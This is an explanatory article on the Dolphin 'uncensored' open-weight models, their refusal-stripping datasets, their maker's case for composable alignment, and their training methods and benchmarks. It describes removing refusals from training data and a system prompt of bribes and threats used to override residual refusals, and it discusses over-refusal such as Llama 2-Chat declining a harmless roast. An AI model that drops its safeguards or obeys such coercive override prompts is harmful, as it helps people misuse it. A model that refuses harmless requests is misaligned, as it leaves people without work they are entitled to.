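# The Dolphin language models of Cognitive Computations, from Llama 2 to Dolphin 3.0

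## The idea behind Dolphin and its Llama 2 versions

Dolphin is a series of chat models that Eric Hartford, a software engineer, and a changing group of collaborators released from 2023 onwards under the name Cognitive Computations. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Hartford took language models that companies such as Meta had already built and trained them further on example conversations, after removing the refusals, the replies in which a model declines a request. He calls the resulting models "uncensored" and says they are meant to leave decisions about values and limits to whoever runs them.

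Hartford says in *The With Programming Language* that he worked as a software engineer for 25 years before moving to AI. He spent part of that time at Microsoft, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*. Cognitive Computations listed "unalignment" among its interests on its page at Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets. Its core values included "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American constitutional right to own guns. The group has since renamed itself Quixi AI, and the Dolphin models have moved to an account called dphn.

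### Base models, fine-tuning and refusals

A Dolphin model normally starts from a base model, which is a language model trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Some early Dolphins, including Dolphin 2.2 70B, descend from Meta's Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public sources, and that training the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, took 1,720,320 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 2-70B*, that version ranked fourth of 19 tracked models on its release in July 2023 and now ranks 214th of 248.

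Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For a chat model, the dataset consists mostly of instructions paired with good answers. Meta fine-tuned its own chat version, Llama 2-Chat, and released it alongside the base model. A chat model usually also accepts a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role and rules. Touvron and colleagues found that their early chat versions stopped following such instructions after a few turns, and they had to build special training examples to make the model follow them for more than twenty.

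Llama 2's chat models also learn to refuse requests during fine-tuning. In one sample from Meta's training data, a user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast of himself. The sample answer declines on the grounds that hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable, and offers constructive feedback instead. The roast would have harmed nobody, but Meta had a reason to train in some caution. It had deliberately left toxic material in the base model's training text, partly so that developers could use the model for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Touvron and colleagues therefore advise deploying Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning.

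Smaller developers' models often picked up refusals from ChatGPT. According to Hartford, people built the instruction datasets for many open chat models by asking ChatGPT questions and saving its answers. When ChatGPT refused, the refusal stayed in the dataset, and a model trained on it learned when and how to refuse. His basic remedy was to remove those examples, along with answers he judged biased or moralising, and otherwise train as before. Bias is harder to recognise than refusal, and a reader commenting on his post asked whether such a filter would replace OpenAI's bias with Hartford's own.

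### Orca and the Dolphin dataset

The training data followed the idea behind Microsoft's Orca method, in which researchers train a smaller model on a stronger model's step-by-step explanations. Suppose the question is how many eggs are left after a cook uses five from each of two dozen-egg boxes. A dataset of bare answers would contain only "14", while an explanation would also show that two boxes hold 24 eggs, that the cook uses 10, and that 24 minus 10 is 14. Researchers hope that by imitating the steps as well as the answer, the smaller model will learn some of the stronger model's way of working through a problem.

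In the model card (the description a developer publishes with a model) for *dolphin-2.2-70b* on Hugging Face, Hartford calls the Dolphin dataset "an open-source implementation of Microsoft's Orca" and thanks Microsoft for the paper and the inspiration. The phrase means that he rebuilt the published method as an open dataset, not that Dolphin is a version of Microsoft's model. Hartford needed a filter because any refusals by the stronger model end up in the data along with its reasoning. He says he modified the dataset "for uncensoring, deduping, cleaning, and quality".

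### Hartford's case for uncensored models

In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford uses "alignment" for the values and limits that a developer trains into a model. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb. Alignment also protects the company behind the service legally and politically. But he objects to the same limits in models that people run themselves.

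He argues that ChatGPT broadly reflects American popular culture, American law and progressive politics, and that models trained on its answers inherit all of this. In his view, Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. He therefore proposes "composable alignment", in which whoever deploys a model adds values and limits to a neutral one that only follows instructions. He told 404 Media that this would let a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood, the American provider of abortions and contraception, each have a suitable AI.

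Deleting refusals does not make a model neutral. When Touvron and colleagues counted identity terms in Llama 2's English training text, 69.4 percent of the documents that mentioned a nationality mentioned "American", and "Christian" was the most common religious term. An uncensored Llama keeps that slant. Somebody who wants a Muslim model still has to build one, so the argument from culture supports doing that extra work, not just deleting refusals.

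His argument from legitimate uses is stronger. A novelist may need to write about murderers and torturers, adults may want erotic role-play, and a curious person may wonder how a bomb works without wanting to make one. Many aligned models refuse all of these requests. The argument seems to me hard to dispute for fiction, and the refusal to write a roast in Meta's example is a milder case of the same overreach. The bomb example is weaker because curious and malicious people can type the same question, and a model has only that question to judge by.

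Hartford also argues from ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want", he writes, comparing the model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he published objections that he had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write. They were that people could misuse such models for harassment and disinformation, that extremist groups could have a model of their own, and that a language model, unlike a toaster, can have effects across a society. He then had GPT-4 write a counter-rebuttal, according to which the law should punish misuse, as it does with cars, and leave the tool alone. Hartford found some validity on both sides and judged his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". Because one system wrote both sides on request, the exchange is useful as a list of arguments but doesn't settle the question. Cars and lighters also come with safety features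 that the manufacturer chose. Ownership is a good reason to let people remove such features, but a weaker one for the manufacturer to leave them out.

His last argument, about engineering, is that anyone who wants to build their own alignment must start from an instruction-following model that has none. This is true only for some deployers. A bank that wants a stricter assistant can add rules on top of an ordinary chat model. The neutral starting point matters when a deployer wants something that the original developer trained the model to refuse, as a sexual-health clinic or a crime writer might well do.

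A practical objection to these arguments is that most people who download an uncensored model will never add safeguards. This is a guess about how people treat defaults, and no count of deployments supports it, but it is reasonable. It weakens some of the four arguments more than others. A novelist who uses the model at home without safeguards is using it exactly as Hartford intends. But composable alignment depends on somebody adding a layer, and without one the model is unaligned. The objection also applies to the concession about public services. Hartford's card advises deployers to "implement your own alignment layer" before they offer the model as a service, but nothing in a downloaded file enforces the advice. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that the makers of open-weight models cannot monitor what users ask, so the developer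 cannot check whether deployers follow it.

Hartford replies that responsibility lies with the user. He also told 404 Media that the information is already in the base model, so his fine-tuning only separates alignment from instruction-following. He has a point, given what Meta left in Llama 2's training text. Still, a chat model is much easier to question than a base model, so fine-tuning makes the same knowledge much easier to reach.

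### From Dolphin 1.0 to Dolphin 2.2 70B

This account of the first Dolphin relies on later model cards. In *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury thank the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) for a grant that made Dolphin 1.0 possible and helped Hartford set up his "homelab", a private collection of computing equipment. By the time of that card, the goal had become a sales line, "You decide the alignment".

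Dolphin 2.2 70B is better documented, and the firm a16z sponsored its training too. Hartford's model card lists StellarBright as the base model. StellarBright was not strictly a base model, because its maker, who uses the name sequelbox, had already fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on open data to improve its knowledge, conversation and technical skill. TheBloke, in *StellarBright*, reproduces the maker's advice to use it as a starting point for more fine-tuning and not as a finished chat model. sequelbox opened the model's page, *Llama2-70B-StellarBright* (2023), on 9 October 2023, which suggests that Dolphin 2.2 70B came out no earlier than that month. The earlier fine-tuning also matters for the uncensoring, because Hartford could filter his own dataset but not what StellarBright had already learned from its data.

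To the Orca-style data he added material from three other projects:

- Airoboros, by the developer Jon Durbin, was there "to increase creativity". According to European Open Source AI Index's *Airoboros* entry, most of Durbin's data is synthetic and comes from self-instruction, a technique in which a language model writes the training examples. Durbin had a16z money as well, as he acknowledges on PyPI's *airoboros* page.
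- WizardLM, one of the datasets that Hartford describes as generated with ChatGPT, supplied practice in conversations of several turns.
- Samantha was Hartford's own companion model, and its data had the same job.

Dolphin's training data also included some of the conversations Hartford had collected for Samantha, a character who offers friendship, holds opinions, and refuses both illegal requests and romance. *Meet Samantha* reports that he spent about $1,000 and six days collecting some 6,000 conversations written by GPT-4. He asked readers not to request an uncensored version. Hartford had argued against built-in limits, but he gave Samantha some, which is consistent with composable alignment if Samantha is seen as a finished product and Dolphin as a starting point. For Dolphin, he left out the material on identity and relationships, and he promised that the new model would give personal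 advice and "care about your feelings".

Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, and took five days on four A100 chips, a total of 480 chip-hours. Training Llama 2 70B itself took 1,720,320 chip-hours, roughly 3,600 times as many. The qLoRA method allowed such a large model to fit on four chips.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes more than 780 GB of graphics memory for a model with 65 billion parameters. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) brought this below 48 GB. The method first quantises the model, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, here 4 instead of the usual 16. Four bits can encode only 16 values. Because the parameters of a trained network tend to follow a bell curve around zero, the method spaces those values so that each covers about an equal share of the parameters. Every block of 64 parameters also needs a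 scaling constant, which adds half a bit per parameter, and compressing the constants reduces that to 0.127 bits.

The compressed model then stays frozen. Next to each large table of parameters W the method places two thin ones, L₁ and L₂. Where a layer used to turn its input X into XW, it now computes

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

with s as a fixed scaling number. Training changes only L₁ and L₂. If W measures 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million numbers, while an L₁ of 8,000 by 16 and an L₂ of 16 by 8,000 hold 256,000 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. For each calculation the software expands W back to 16 bits, so the low precision affects storage and not the multiplication. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality against full 16-bit fine-tuning. Hartford was less sure. When he planned to use the technique on a large Samantha, because he had only four chips at a time, he expected a loss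 that "should be acceptable".

The card on Hugging Face lists a score of 69.18 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 56.79 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 and 56.8 in Meta's own tests. The comparison is rough because Meta gave its model eight worked maths examples beforehand, while the Dolphin test gave five. One would expect step-by-step explanations to help on GSM8K in particular, but the scores show no improvement there. None of the six tests on the card measures whether the model refuses less or obeys its system prompt, which were Dolphin's aims.

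With this release, Hartford committed to using ChatML for all his future models. ChatML is a text format that marks which parts of a conversation are system prompt, user or assistant. In his example on the model card, he uses the system prompt to describe an AI that the US Navy created to help train dolphins for combat, and to instruct it to obey an authorised handler. The user then asks how to train a dolphin to attack with head-mounted lasers, and Hartford leaves the answer blank.

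Few people could have run *dolphin-2.2-70b* at home. Its original files on Hugging Face total about 138 GB. TheBloke, also with a16z's support, published quantised copies of 29 to 73 GB in *dolphin-2.2-70B-GGUF* and warned of significant quality loss in the smallest. The balanced 4-bit copy he recommended still needed about 44 GB of memory.

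## Dolphin on Mistral 7B and Mixtral, late 2023

Dolphin 2.2 70B was too large for most home computers. In October 2023 Hartford also released a version of Dolphin based on Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI with about a tenth as many parameters. Two months later he released one based on Mixtral, the company's much larger second model, and that version became the best known of the early Dolphin models.

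### Dolphin 2.1 and Axolotl

*Dolphin 2.1* reports that four epochs took 48 hours on four A100 chips, or 192 chip-hours, compared with 480 for the 70B model. The venture firm a16z again sponsored the training. Dolphin 2.1's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Hartford promised in the model card to use ChatML in all later releases, and repeated the promise with Dolphin 2.2 70B.

He thanks TheBloke and Wing Lian for advice. Lian wrote Axolotl, the software that ran the training. In an interview for Latent Space's *The Busy Person's Intro to Finetuning & Open Source AI*, Lian says he taught himself to train language models after he sprained a knee ligament skiing in March 2023 and could no longer play soccer. He was annoyed that every dataset on Hugging Face seemed to use its own prompt format, and that the existing tools made him retype or paste long lists of settings for each run. Axolotl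 reads the settings from a single file, and it converts and mixes the datasets itself, which suits a model like Dolphin that combines data from several projects. Lian added support for qLoRA within seven days of its announcement.

Axolotl also saves computing time by "packing" several short training examples into one sequence. Software normally fills short examples up with padding tokens to make them the same length as longer ones, which wastes computation. Lian said in Cerebral Valley's *Axolotl is Flying the Flag for Open-Source AI* in 2025 that packing often cuts the number of training steps by a factor of two to six. He was by then running Axolotl as a company.

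On Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, Dolphin 2.1 averaged 53.47, with 63.32 on MMLU and 20.77 on GSM8K, a maths test. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) measured Mistral 7B itself at 62.5 on MMLU, so fine-tuning hardly changed that score. Dolphin 2.1's maths score was far below the 56.79 of Dolphin 2.2 70B. A score of 7.56 on DROP, a reading test, makes the average misleadingly low; the other six tests average 61.1. Lian put little trust in such tables. He told Latent Space that benchmark questions can slip into training data, which lets a model answer them correctly without having learned the skill.

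For his sample output, Hartford used a system prompt describing an expert mechanic who is "uncensored" and always answers. The user wants to make a 2010 Honda Civic faster and as loud as possible. Dolphin complies and suggests several modifications, but it also warns about reliability and emissions and recommends a professional mechanic, so the filtering did not remove all of the cautious tone of ordinary chatbots.

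Version 2.2 added the Samantha and WizardLM material that Hartford also used for the 70B model. It was overfitted, meaning that it reproduced the habits of its training data too literally. On 30 October he uploaded a repaired version, Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.2.1-mistral-7b* (2023). His model card says that the previous version reasoned step by step unasked and was "too compliant even when the request made no sense". Both faults look like exaggerations of the dataset, which contained step-by-step explanations and lacked refusals. The second is a problem even for a project that wanted compliance, because someone who asks a nonsensical question usually needs to be told so, and a model has to learn to do that from its training.

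### How Mixtral works

On 8 December 2023 Mistral AI posted, without explanation, a link to an 87 GB download of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. The developer Simon Willison calls this "a neat marketing trick" in *Mixtral of experts*.

In an ordinary language model of this kind, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer, called the feed-forward block. Mixtral has eight such blocks in each of its 32 layers. These are the "experts". A small router picks two of them for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

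y = Σ G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where G(x) = Softmax(Top2(x · W))

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token at that point, and Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for x. The router multiplies x by its table W to get eight scores, one per expert. Top2 keeps the two highest, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The other six experts get a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them.

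Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) gives the model's total as 46.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 12.9 billion. The total is less than the 56 billion suggested by the name 8x7B because the experts share the rest of the network. The difference between the two published figures is the six experts that each token skips, so each expert holds about 5.6 billion parameters across all layers, and the shared part holds about 1.6 billion.

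The design saves computation but not memory. Mixtral runs at about the speed of a 12.9-billion-parameter model, but all eight experts must stay in memory because the router chooses experts again for every token in every layer. Someone who only wants a programming assistant also can't keep the "programming expert" and delete the others. When Jiang and colleagues tracked which experts the router chose, they found almost the same distribution for biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they did find related more to syntax. For example, the router always sent indentation in code to the same experts.

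Mixtral appealed to Hartford because it was about as good as Llama 2 70B but needed less than a fifth of the computation per token. In Mistral AI's tests, Mixtral scored 70.6 on MMLU, compared with 69.9 for Llama 2 70B, and 40.2 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 29.3. It also had an Apache 2.0 licence.

### Training Dolphin 2.5

In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford describes the first days as "a grand puzzle". Mistral AI had published the parameters but no instructions, and hobbyists worked out together how to run and fine-tune the model. To move quickly, he cancelled a half-finished coding model, dolphin-coder-deepseek-33b, to free the hardware, and began training on Saturday 9 December, before Axolotl supported Mixtral. Axolotl then added support for an unofficial conversion by a group called DiscoLM, and he had to start again. On Monday 11 December, Mistral AI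 released its official version for Hugging Face's software, which required more changes to Axolotl and a second restart.

The successful training run for Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b* (2023) used qLoRA on four A100 chips and took three days to make one and a half passes over the data. Hartford uploaded the first files on 14 December, six days after Mixtral became available for download.

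In *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8x7b*, Hartford lists Samantha and WizardLM as removed from the training data, though he had added them only that autumn. He replaced them with three general datasets by other developers, Synthia, OpenHermes and Pure-Dove, and kept Airoboros. For programming, he added Dolphin-Coder, which he had written for the cancelled model, and two Magicoder sets that, judging by their names, hold 75,000 and 110,000 examples. He filtered out refusals as before and also added system prompts to the training examples. The system prompts bear directly on his aim because a model that rarely sees them in training is less likely to follow them later.

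Mixtral has a context window of 32,000 tokens. Hartford fine-tuned Dolphin with a 16,000-token context, so the model's handling of longer conversations depends on Mistral AI's training of the base model.

He calls this Dolphin "*really good* at coding", but the only evidence on the model card is one example. Asked to choose and solve a hard problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, the model wrote a program to find the largest block of ones in a grid. For each 1, the program reads the row above, even from the top row, so it crashes on any grid with a 1 in that row. One flawed program proves little about the model, although he chose it as the example.

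The sponsor this time was Convai, whose software lets characters in games and virtual worlds hold conversations. Mukherjee (2023), in *Introducing Convai*, argues that the right amount of moderation depends on the setting, because an AI tutor for children needs strict filters, while a villain in a game will say things that ordinary filters flag. This is close to Hartford's composable alignment, and the villain is as good an example for it as his novelist. But Convai handles doubtful cases differently. Mukherjee writes that it prefers the stricter rules when it isn't confident in its filters.

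### Why the model still refused

Before the release, Hartford had planned to make Dolphin "super uncensored" with further training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. He dropped the plan because the model already seemed uncensored enough. On the model card he warns that users "still might need to encourage it in the system prompt".

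A reader of Hartford's blog tested Dolphin by asking how to get away with murder, and it answered that it could not assist with illegal actions. Hartford replied that he had trained it without refusals, but that the base model still had its own opinions, and that users had to rely on the system prompt.

His explanation is plausible. Mistral AI trained Mixtral on text from the open web, which by 2023 included many examples of chatbots declining requests, and the model could have learned to imitate them. But Mistral AI warned that its own chat version, without a prompt that bans some outputs, "will just follow whatever instructions are given". Hartford's filter may also have missed some refusals, especially in the datasets he had just added. He published no test to distinguish the two causes.

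His remedy was a system prompt, soon well known, that combined a demand for total obedience with imaginary bribes and threats. He found that it made the model "really over-the-top uncensored". It was not reliable, though, and the reader with the murder question reported having used it. As a side effect, Dolphin's answers sometimes ended with a statement that it had received its bribe. The model was treating the prompt as material for its answer instead of following it silently. Hartford was already collecting training data for Dolphin 3.0 and hoped it would fix this by making the purpose of a system prompt clearer.

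This is a problem for composable alignment, because the system prompt first had to override values the model already had. A deployer could accept some leftover refusals or use a prompt that pushed the model to an extreme, but neither gave a neutral starting point. Many home users probably never faced this choice. In the version for Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models with one command, the default system prompt only identifies the model as Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant.

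### Fitting Mixtral on a home computer

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, Mixtral's 46.7 billion parameters take up about 93 GB. (Mistral AI's download is listed as 87 GB, which is the same size with a gigabyte counted as 2³⁰ bytes.) Hartford recommended two A100 chips or four of Nvidia's A6000 workstation cards for running Dolphin at that precision.

Quantisation made the model small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer. The common 4-bit format works in blocks, as qLoRA does, but spaces its 16 values evenly. For each block of 32 parameters, the software stores the lowest value and a step size, and for each parameter it stores only the number of steps to add. If a block starts at −0.30 with a step of 0.05, a parameter of 0.12 is stored as 8 steps, which the software reads back as 0.10 when the model runs. Including the lowest values and step sizes, the format takes 4.5 bits per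 parameter, or about 26 GB for the whole model.

Most people got such files from TheBloke, the developer who had also quantised Dolphin 2.2 70B. He converted other people's models into files of many sizes, so users could pick one that fitted their machine. llama.cpp, a program that runs quantised models on ordinary processors, had gained support for Mixtral on 13 December, only the day before Hartford's upload. The figures below come from TheBloke's *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8X7B*. The number in each name gives the nominal bit count.

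| Version | File size | Memory needed | TheBloke's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 15.64 GB | 18.14 GB | significant quality loss |
| Q3_K_M | 20.36 GB | 22.86 GB | high quality loss |
| Q4_K_M | 26.44 GB | 28.94 GB | balanced, recommended |
| Q5_K_M | 32.23 GB | 34.73 GB | very low quality loss, recommended |
| Q6_K | 38.38 GB | 40.88 GB | extremely low quality loss |
| Q8_0 | 49.62 GB | 52.12 GB | extremely low quality loss, not recommended |

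Ollama's files are about the same size. *dolphin-mixtral:8x7b-v2.5-q4_K_S* takes 27 GB, and *dolphin-mixtral:8x7b-v2.6-q5_K_M*, which contains the next version of Dolphin, takes 33 GB. Hartford preferred Q5_K_M but expected people with 32 GB of memory to need a 4-bit or even a 3-bit copy. He wasn't sure whether the 2-bit copy would run in 16 GB. By TheBloke's figures, it would not unless a graphics card held part of the model.

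Graphics cards are faster, but few had enough memory. TheBloke's other *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8X7B* model card lists files that run only on graphics cards, and the smallest 4-bit one is 23.81 GB. An Nvidia RTX 3090, a top consumer card of which Hartford owned two, has 24 GB, which leaves almost no room for the conversation. "Home computer" therefore meant an expensive desktop or a Mac with plenty of memory, not an average laptop.

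### What Dolphin 2.6 repaired

Hartford soon released version 2.6 on several base models, again with Convai's sponsorship. In *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, the edition built on a small Microsoft model, Hartford and Fernandes report that fixing a mistake in the training configuration "improved the quality a lot", but they don't say what the mistake was. The model averaged 61.7 on six tests, compared with 61.1 for Dolphin 2.1 on the same tests. Dolphin 2.1's lower average of 53.47 also includes DROP. The gain is in maths, where the GSM8K score rose from 20.77 to 58.07. Because the base model changed too, it's impossible to tell from the scores how much the fix contributed.

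In *Dolphin 2.6 Mistral 7b*, Hartford also reports that the ChatML end-of-turn token now has the same ID as the base model's end-of-text token, so that programs such as KoboldAI recognise it. He thanks the Magicoder team for changing their licence to allow commercial use. Dolphin 2.5, which was trained on Magicoder's data, had already been released under a licence that allowed commercial use, so the change resolved a possible conflict.

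The Capybara dataset replaced Synthia and Pure-Dove, which had been in the training data for one version. The dataset list in TheBloke's *dolphin-2.6-mixtral-8x7b-GGUF* shows the same change for the Mixtral edition. Hartford also brought back the Samantha-based empathy data for the Phi-2 and Mistral 7B editions, "due to popular demand".

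## Dolphin 2.9 and 3.0: Llama 3, Qwen and control by system prompt

In December 2023, Dolphin needed an extreme system prompt to override what its base model had learned. For version 2.9, released in 2024 and based on Meta's new Llama 3, Hartford's team added training data about system prompts, but this made the model give its system prompt too much weight.

Hartford made Dolphin 2.9 with Lucas Atkins and Fernando Fernandes. The cloud company Crusoe provided the hardware. According to Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, the team trained all of the 8B model's parameters in 2.5 days on eight L40S cards. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b* reports that the 70B model also took 2.5 days to train, using qLoRA on eight of Nvidia's faster H100 chips.

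The main new ability was function calling, in which a model writes a request for other software to carry out. If a user asks about tomorrow's weather, for instance, the model writes the name of a weather function and a city in a fixed format. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses in its answer.

### The system-message fault

The training data for 2.9 included a file named SystemConversations. After the release, the team found that this file made the model talk about the "SYSTEM MESSAGE" far too much. For example, a shoe shop might use the system prompt to make Dolphin recommend running shoes without customers noticing the instruction. Dolphin might then tell a customer who asked about socks that its system message only covers running shoes. Dolphin 2.5 similarly ended answers by announcing that it had received its bribe.

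As a stopgap, the team suggested adding another line to the system prompt saying that Dolphin "avoids discussing the system message unless directly asked about it". The line was easy to add, but it only helped people who read the notice.

The proper fix was version 2.9.1, which existed by 13 May 2024, when mlx-community uploaded *dolphin-2.9.1-qwen-110b-8bit*, a converted copy of one edition. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9.1 Llama 3 8b* attributes the problems to two datasets. SystemChat, evidently the same system-prompt data under another name, had made the model "too reliant on the system prompt" and caused it to mention the prompt too often. UltraChat, a general conversation dataset, had made some answers too short. The team removed both and retrained the model.

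The published settings for the two 8B versions support this. The lists of data match except for the two missing files, and the learning rate and number of passes are the same. Training time fell from 2.5 days to 1.5 on the same hardware, which suggests that the two files had supplied about 40 percent of the text. The team did not publish counts of how often the fault occurred before and after, so the claim that the change worked rests on the team's own judgement.

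Training for too long may have been a second cause. In the training log for 2.9, the model's error on a small held-out sample fell to 0.617 by the end of the second pass and rose to about 0.66 in the third, while its error on the training text kept falling. This usually means a model has begun to memorise its examples, including their quirks. But 2.9.1 was also trained for three passes, so if the habit did go away in that version, the data was the main cause.

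After dropping the data, the team still had to teach Dolphin what a system prompt is for. The model card *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B*, for an edition built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, again lists a SystemChat file in its settings, but not UltraChat. The group's page at Quixi AI also offers a SystemChat-2.0 with 141,000 examples. The team had apparently reworked the data, but the 2.9.2 card doesn't explain what changed.

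### Spectrum: training only some of the layers

The 70B edition of Dolphin 2.9 was trained with qLoRA, which freezes the whole model and trains thin extra tables beside it. The 70B edition of 2.9.1 instead used the method described in *Spectrum* (Hartford, Atkins and colleagues, 2024), which trains some of the model's own tables in full and freezes the rest. It is difficult to choose which tables to train.

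They start from a standard piece of algebra. Any table of parameters W can be broken up as

W = USVᵀ

where U and V hold directions and S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly W stretches its input along each direction. A table of pure random numbers has singular values too, but random matrix theory predicts how large they can get. For a table with m rows and n columns, Spectrum puts the ceiling at

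ε = σ(1 + √(m/n))

with σ as a measure of spread. (The team estimates σ from the middle half of the values, so that a few extreme ones don't distort it.) A singular value above the ceiling is unlikely to be chance, and Spectrum counts it as signal. Everything below counts as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

SNR = (sum of singular values above ε) / (sum of singular values below ε)

If a table has singular values of 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1 and the ceiling is 3, the signal is 16, the noise is 4 and the ratio is 4. To make tables comparable, the software divides this ratio by the largest singular value, 10, which gives 0.4.

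Spectrum ranks each kind of table separately. An 8B Llama has 32 layers, each with seven large tables that serve different functions. Spectrum compares the 32 tables of each kind and, by default, trains the top 25 percent, or eight of them. Freezing the rest saves memory because training stores extra numbers for every parameter it changes.

To test the method, Hartford and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in five ways on Airoboros, one of the datasets used to train the early Dolphin models. Crusoe again provided the eight L40S GPUs.

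| Method | Memory per card, eight cards | Memory on a single card | Time on eight cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24.92 GB | did not fit | 1 h 43 min |
| Spectrum, top 50% | 20.50 GB | 34.65 GB | 1 h 27 min |
| QLoRA | 21.25 GB | 23.39 GB | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectrum, top 25% | 19.18 GB | 27.46 GB | 1 h 6 min |
| Spectrum, top 25%, with QLoRA | 16.95 GB | 21.18 GB | 55 min |

Spectrum's default setting cut training time by more than a third compared with full fine-tuning. On a single card, it needs more memory than QLoRA because most of the memory goes to loading the model, which QLoRA compresses. The paper says that Spectrum beats QLoRA on everything except single-card memory, but training with Spectrum's 50 percent setting took nine minutes longer than with QLoRA.

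The paper reports that training the top half of the layers matched or beat full fine-tuning on standard tests, and that training the top quarter sometimes did too. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small dataset. The paper also omits an obvious comparison with training a random quarter of the layers, so it shows that training a quarter can be enough, but not that the signal-to-noise ratio is a good way to choose which quarter.

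The split itself is also open to some doubt. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds that the smallest singular values in language models also depart from what randomness predicts, and that removing these departures damages the model. Some of what Spectrum treats as noise is therefore learned information. This is a limited problem for Spectrum because it deletes nothing, so any layer it misclassifies as noisy stays unchanged from the base model.

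The model cards for 2.9.1 and 2.9.2 don't mention Spectrum but refer to parameters "selected by Laser Scanner", which is almost certainly an earlier name for the same method. In the card for the 2.9.1 edition on Qwen1.5 110B, Quixi AI links the phrase to a script in a project called laserRMT, and RMT is the usual abbreviation for random matrix theory. The Spectrum paper lists that model among the Dolphins trained with Spectrum. It also lists the 2.9.1 edition on Llama 3 70B. That edition's card, copied in DeepInfra's *dolphin 2.9.1 llama 3 70b*, names Laser Scanner too and gives a training time of three days on eight H100s.

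The settings for the Qwen2 72B edition also fit, since they list 36 of the model's 80 layers for each kind of table, or 45 percent, the same share that the paper reports for the 110B model. Even at that share, the 110B model needed 710 GB of memory, more than the 640 GB on eight H100s, so the team had to move some parameters into the computer's ordinary memory.

Spectrum was also used outside Dolphin. Arcee AI, where Atkins and Fernandes worked, built the method into its training product, according to the company's *What is Spectrum?*. *How to fine-tune open LLMs in 2025 with Hugging Face*, a general guide, introduces it alongside QLoRA.

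### Dolphin 2.9.4

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B on 23 July 2024, according to Epoch AI. Dolphin 2.9.4 is based on that model. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9.4 Llama 3.1 8b* describes it as "especially trained to obey the system prompt". It is hard to tell how it was trained to do this, because the published settings list only one data file, which was one of thirteen in 2.9.1, and do not list SystemChat. The list is probably incomplete, since the training log implies about 2.4 billion tokens per pass, nearly three times the total in 2.9's data.

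The card's test results include IFEval, a set of about 500 instructions that a program can check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the example "write in more than 400 words". Dolphin 2.9.4 did poorly for a model whose selling point was obedience. By the strict count, it followed 36.0 percent of the individual instructions and satisfied every instruction in only 21.8 percent of the prompts.

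### Building Dolphin 3.0

Dolphin 3.0, which Hartford had been planning since 2023, came out around New Year 2025. He made it with Ben Gitter and a developer who uses the name BlouseJury. It came in several small sizes, including three built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Featherless, a hosting company, dates the smallest to 29 December 2024 (*Dolphin3.0 Qwen2.5 0.5B*, 2024) and the next two to 2 and 3 January 2025 (*Dolphin3.0 Qwen2.5 1.5B*, 2025; *Dolphin3.0 Qwen2.5 3b*, 2025). QuixiAI's collection page, *Dolphin 3.0*, also lists versions built on Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 and two built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It shows quantised files for the Llama 3.1 8B version from 5 January.

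This project was better equipped than the early Dolphins, which Hartford had trained on four chips. According to Hartford and colleagues' list of sponsors, Crusoe lent sixteen L40S cards for training and testing, Akash provided eight H100s on demand, and Lazarus lent another sixteen H100s. The chip company Cerebras ran the language model that labelled the data.

The data had changed too. In 2023 Hartford rebuilt Microsoft's Orca method himself, but Dolphin 3.0 used Orca datasets that Microsoft had published, along with open collections of code, maths, function calls and general conversation from groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face. The team scored examples with an existing reward model, which rates answers, and added to them using DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The acknowledgements list no system-prompt dataset, but they cover outside creators and may leave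 out the team's own work.

Open datasets contain refusals, and there were too many examples to check by hand, about five million according to Cerebras' *Dolphin* (2025). A language model labelled each conversation for features such as refusals, disclaimers and personal data, so the team could filter by label. Cerebras says its service cut the work from three weeks to two days by raising the rate from 20 requests a minute to 200.

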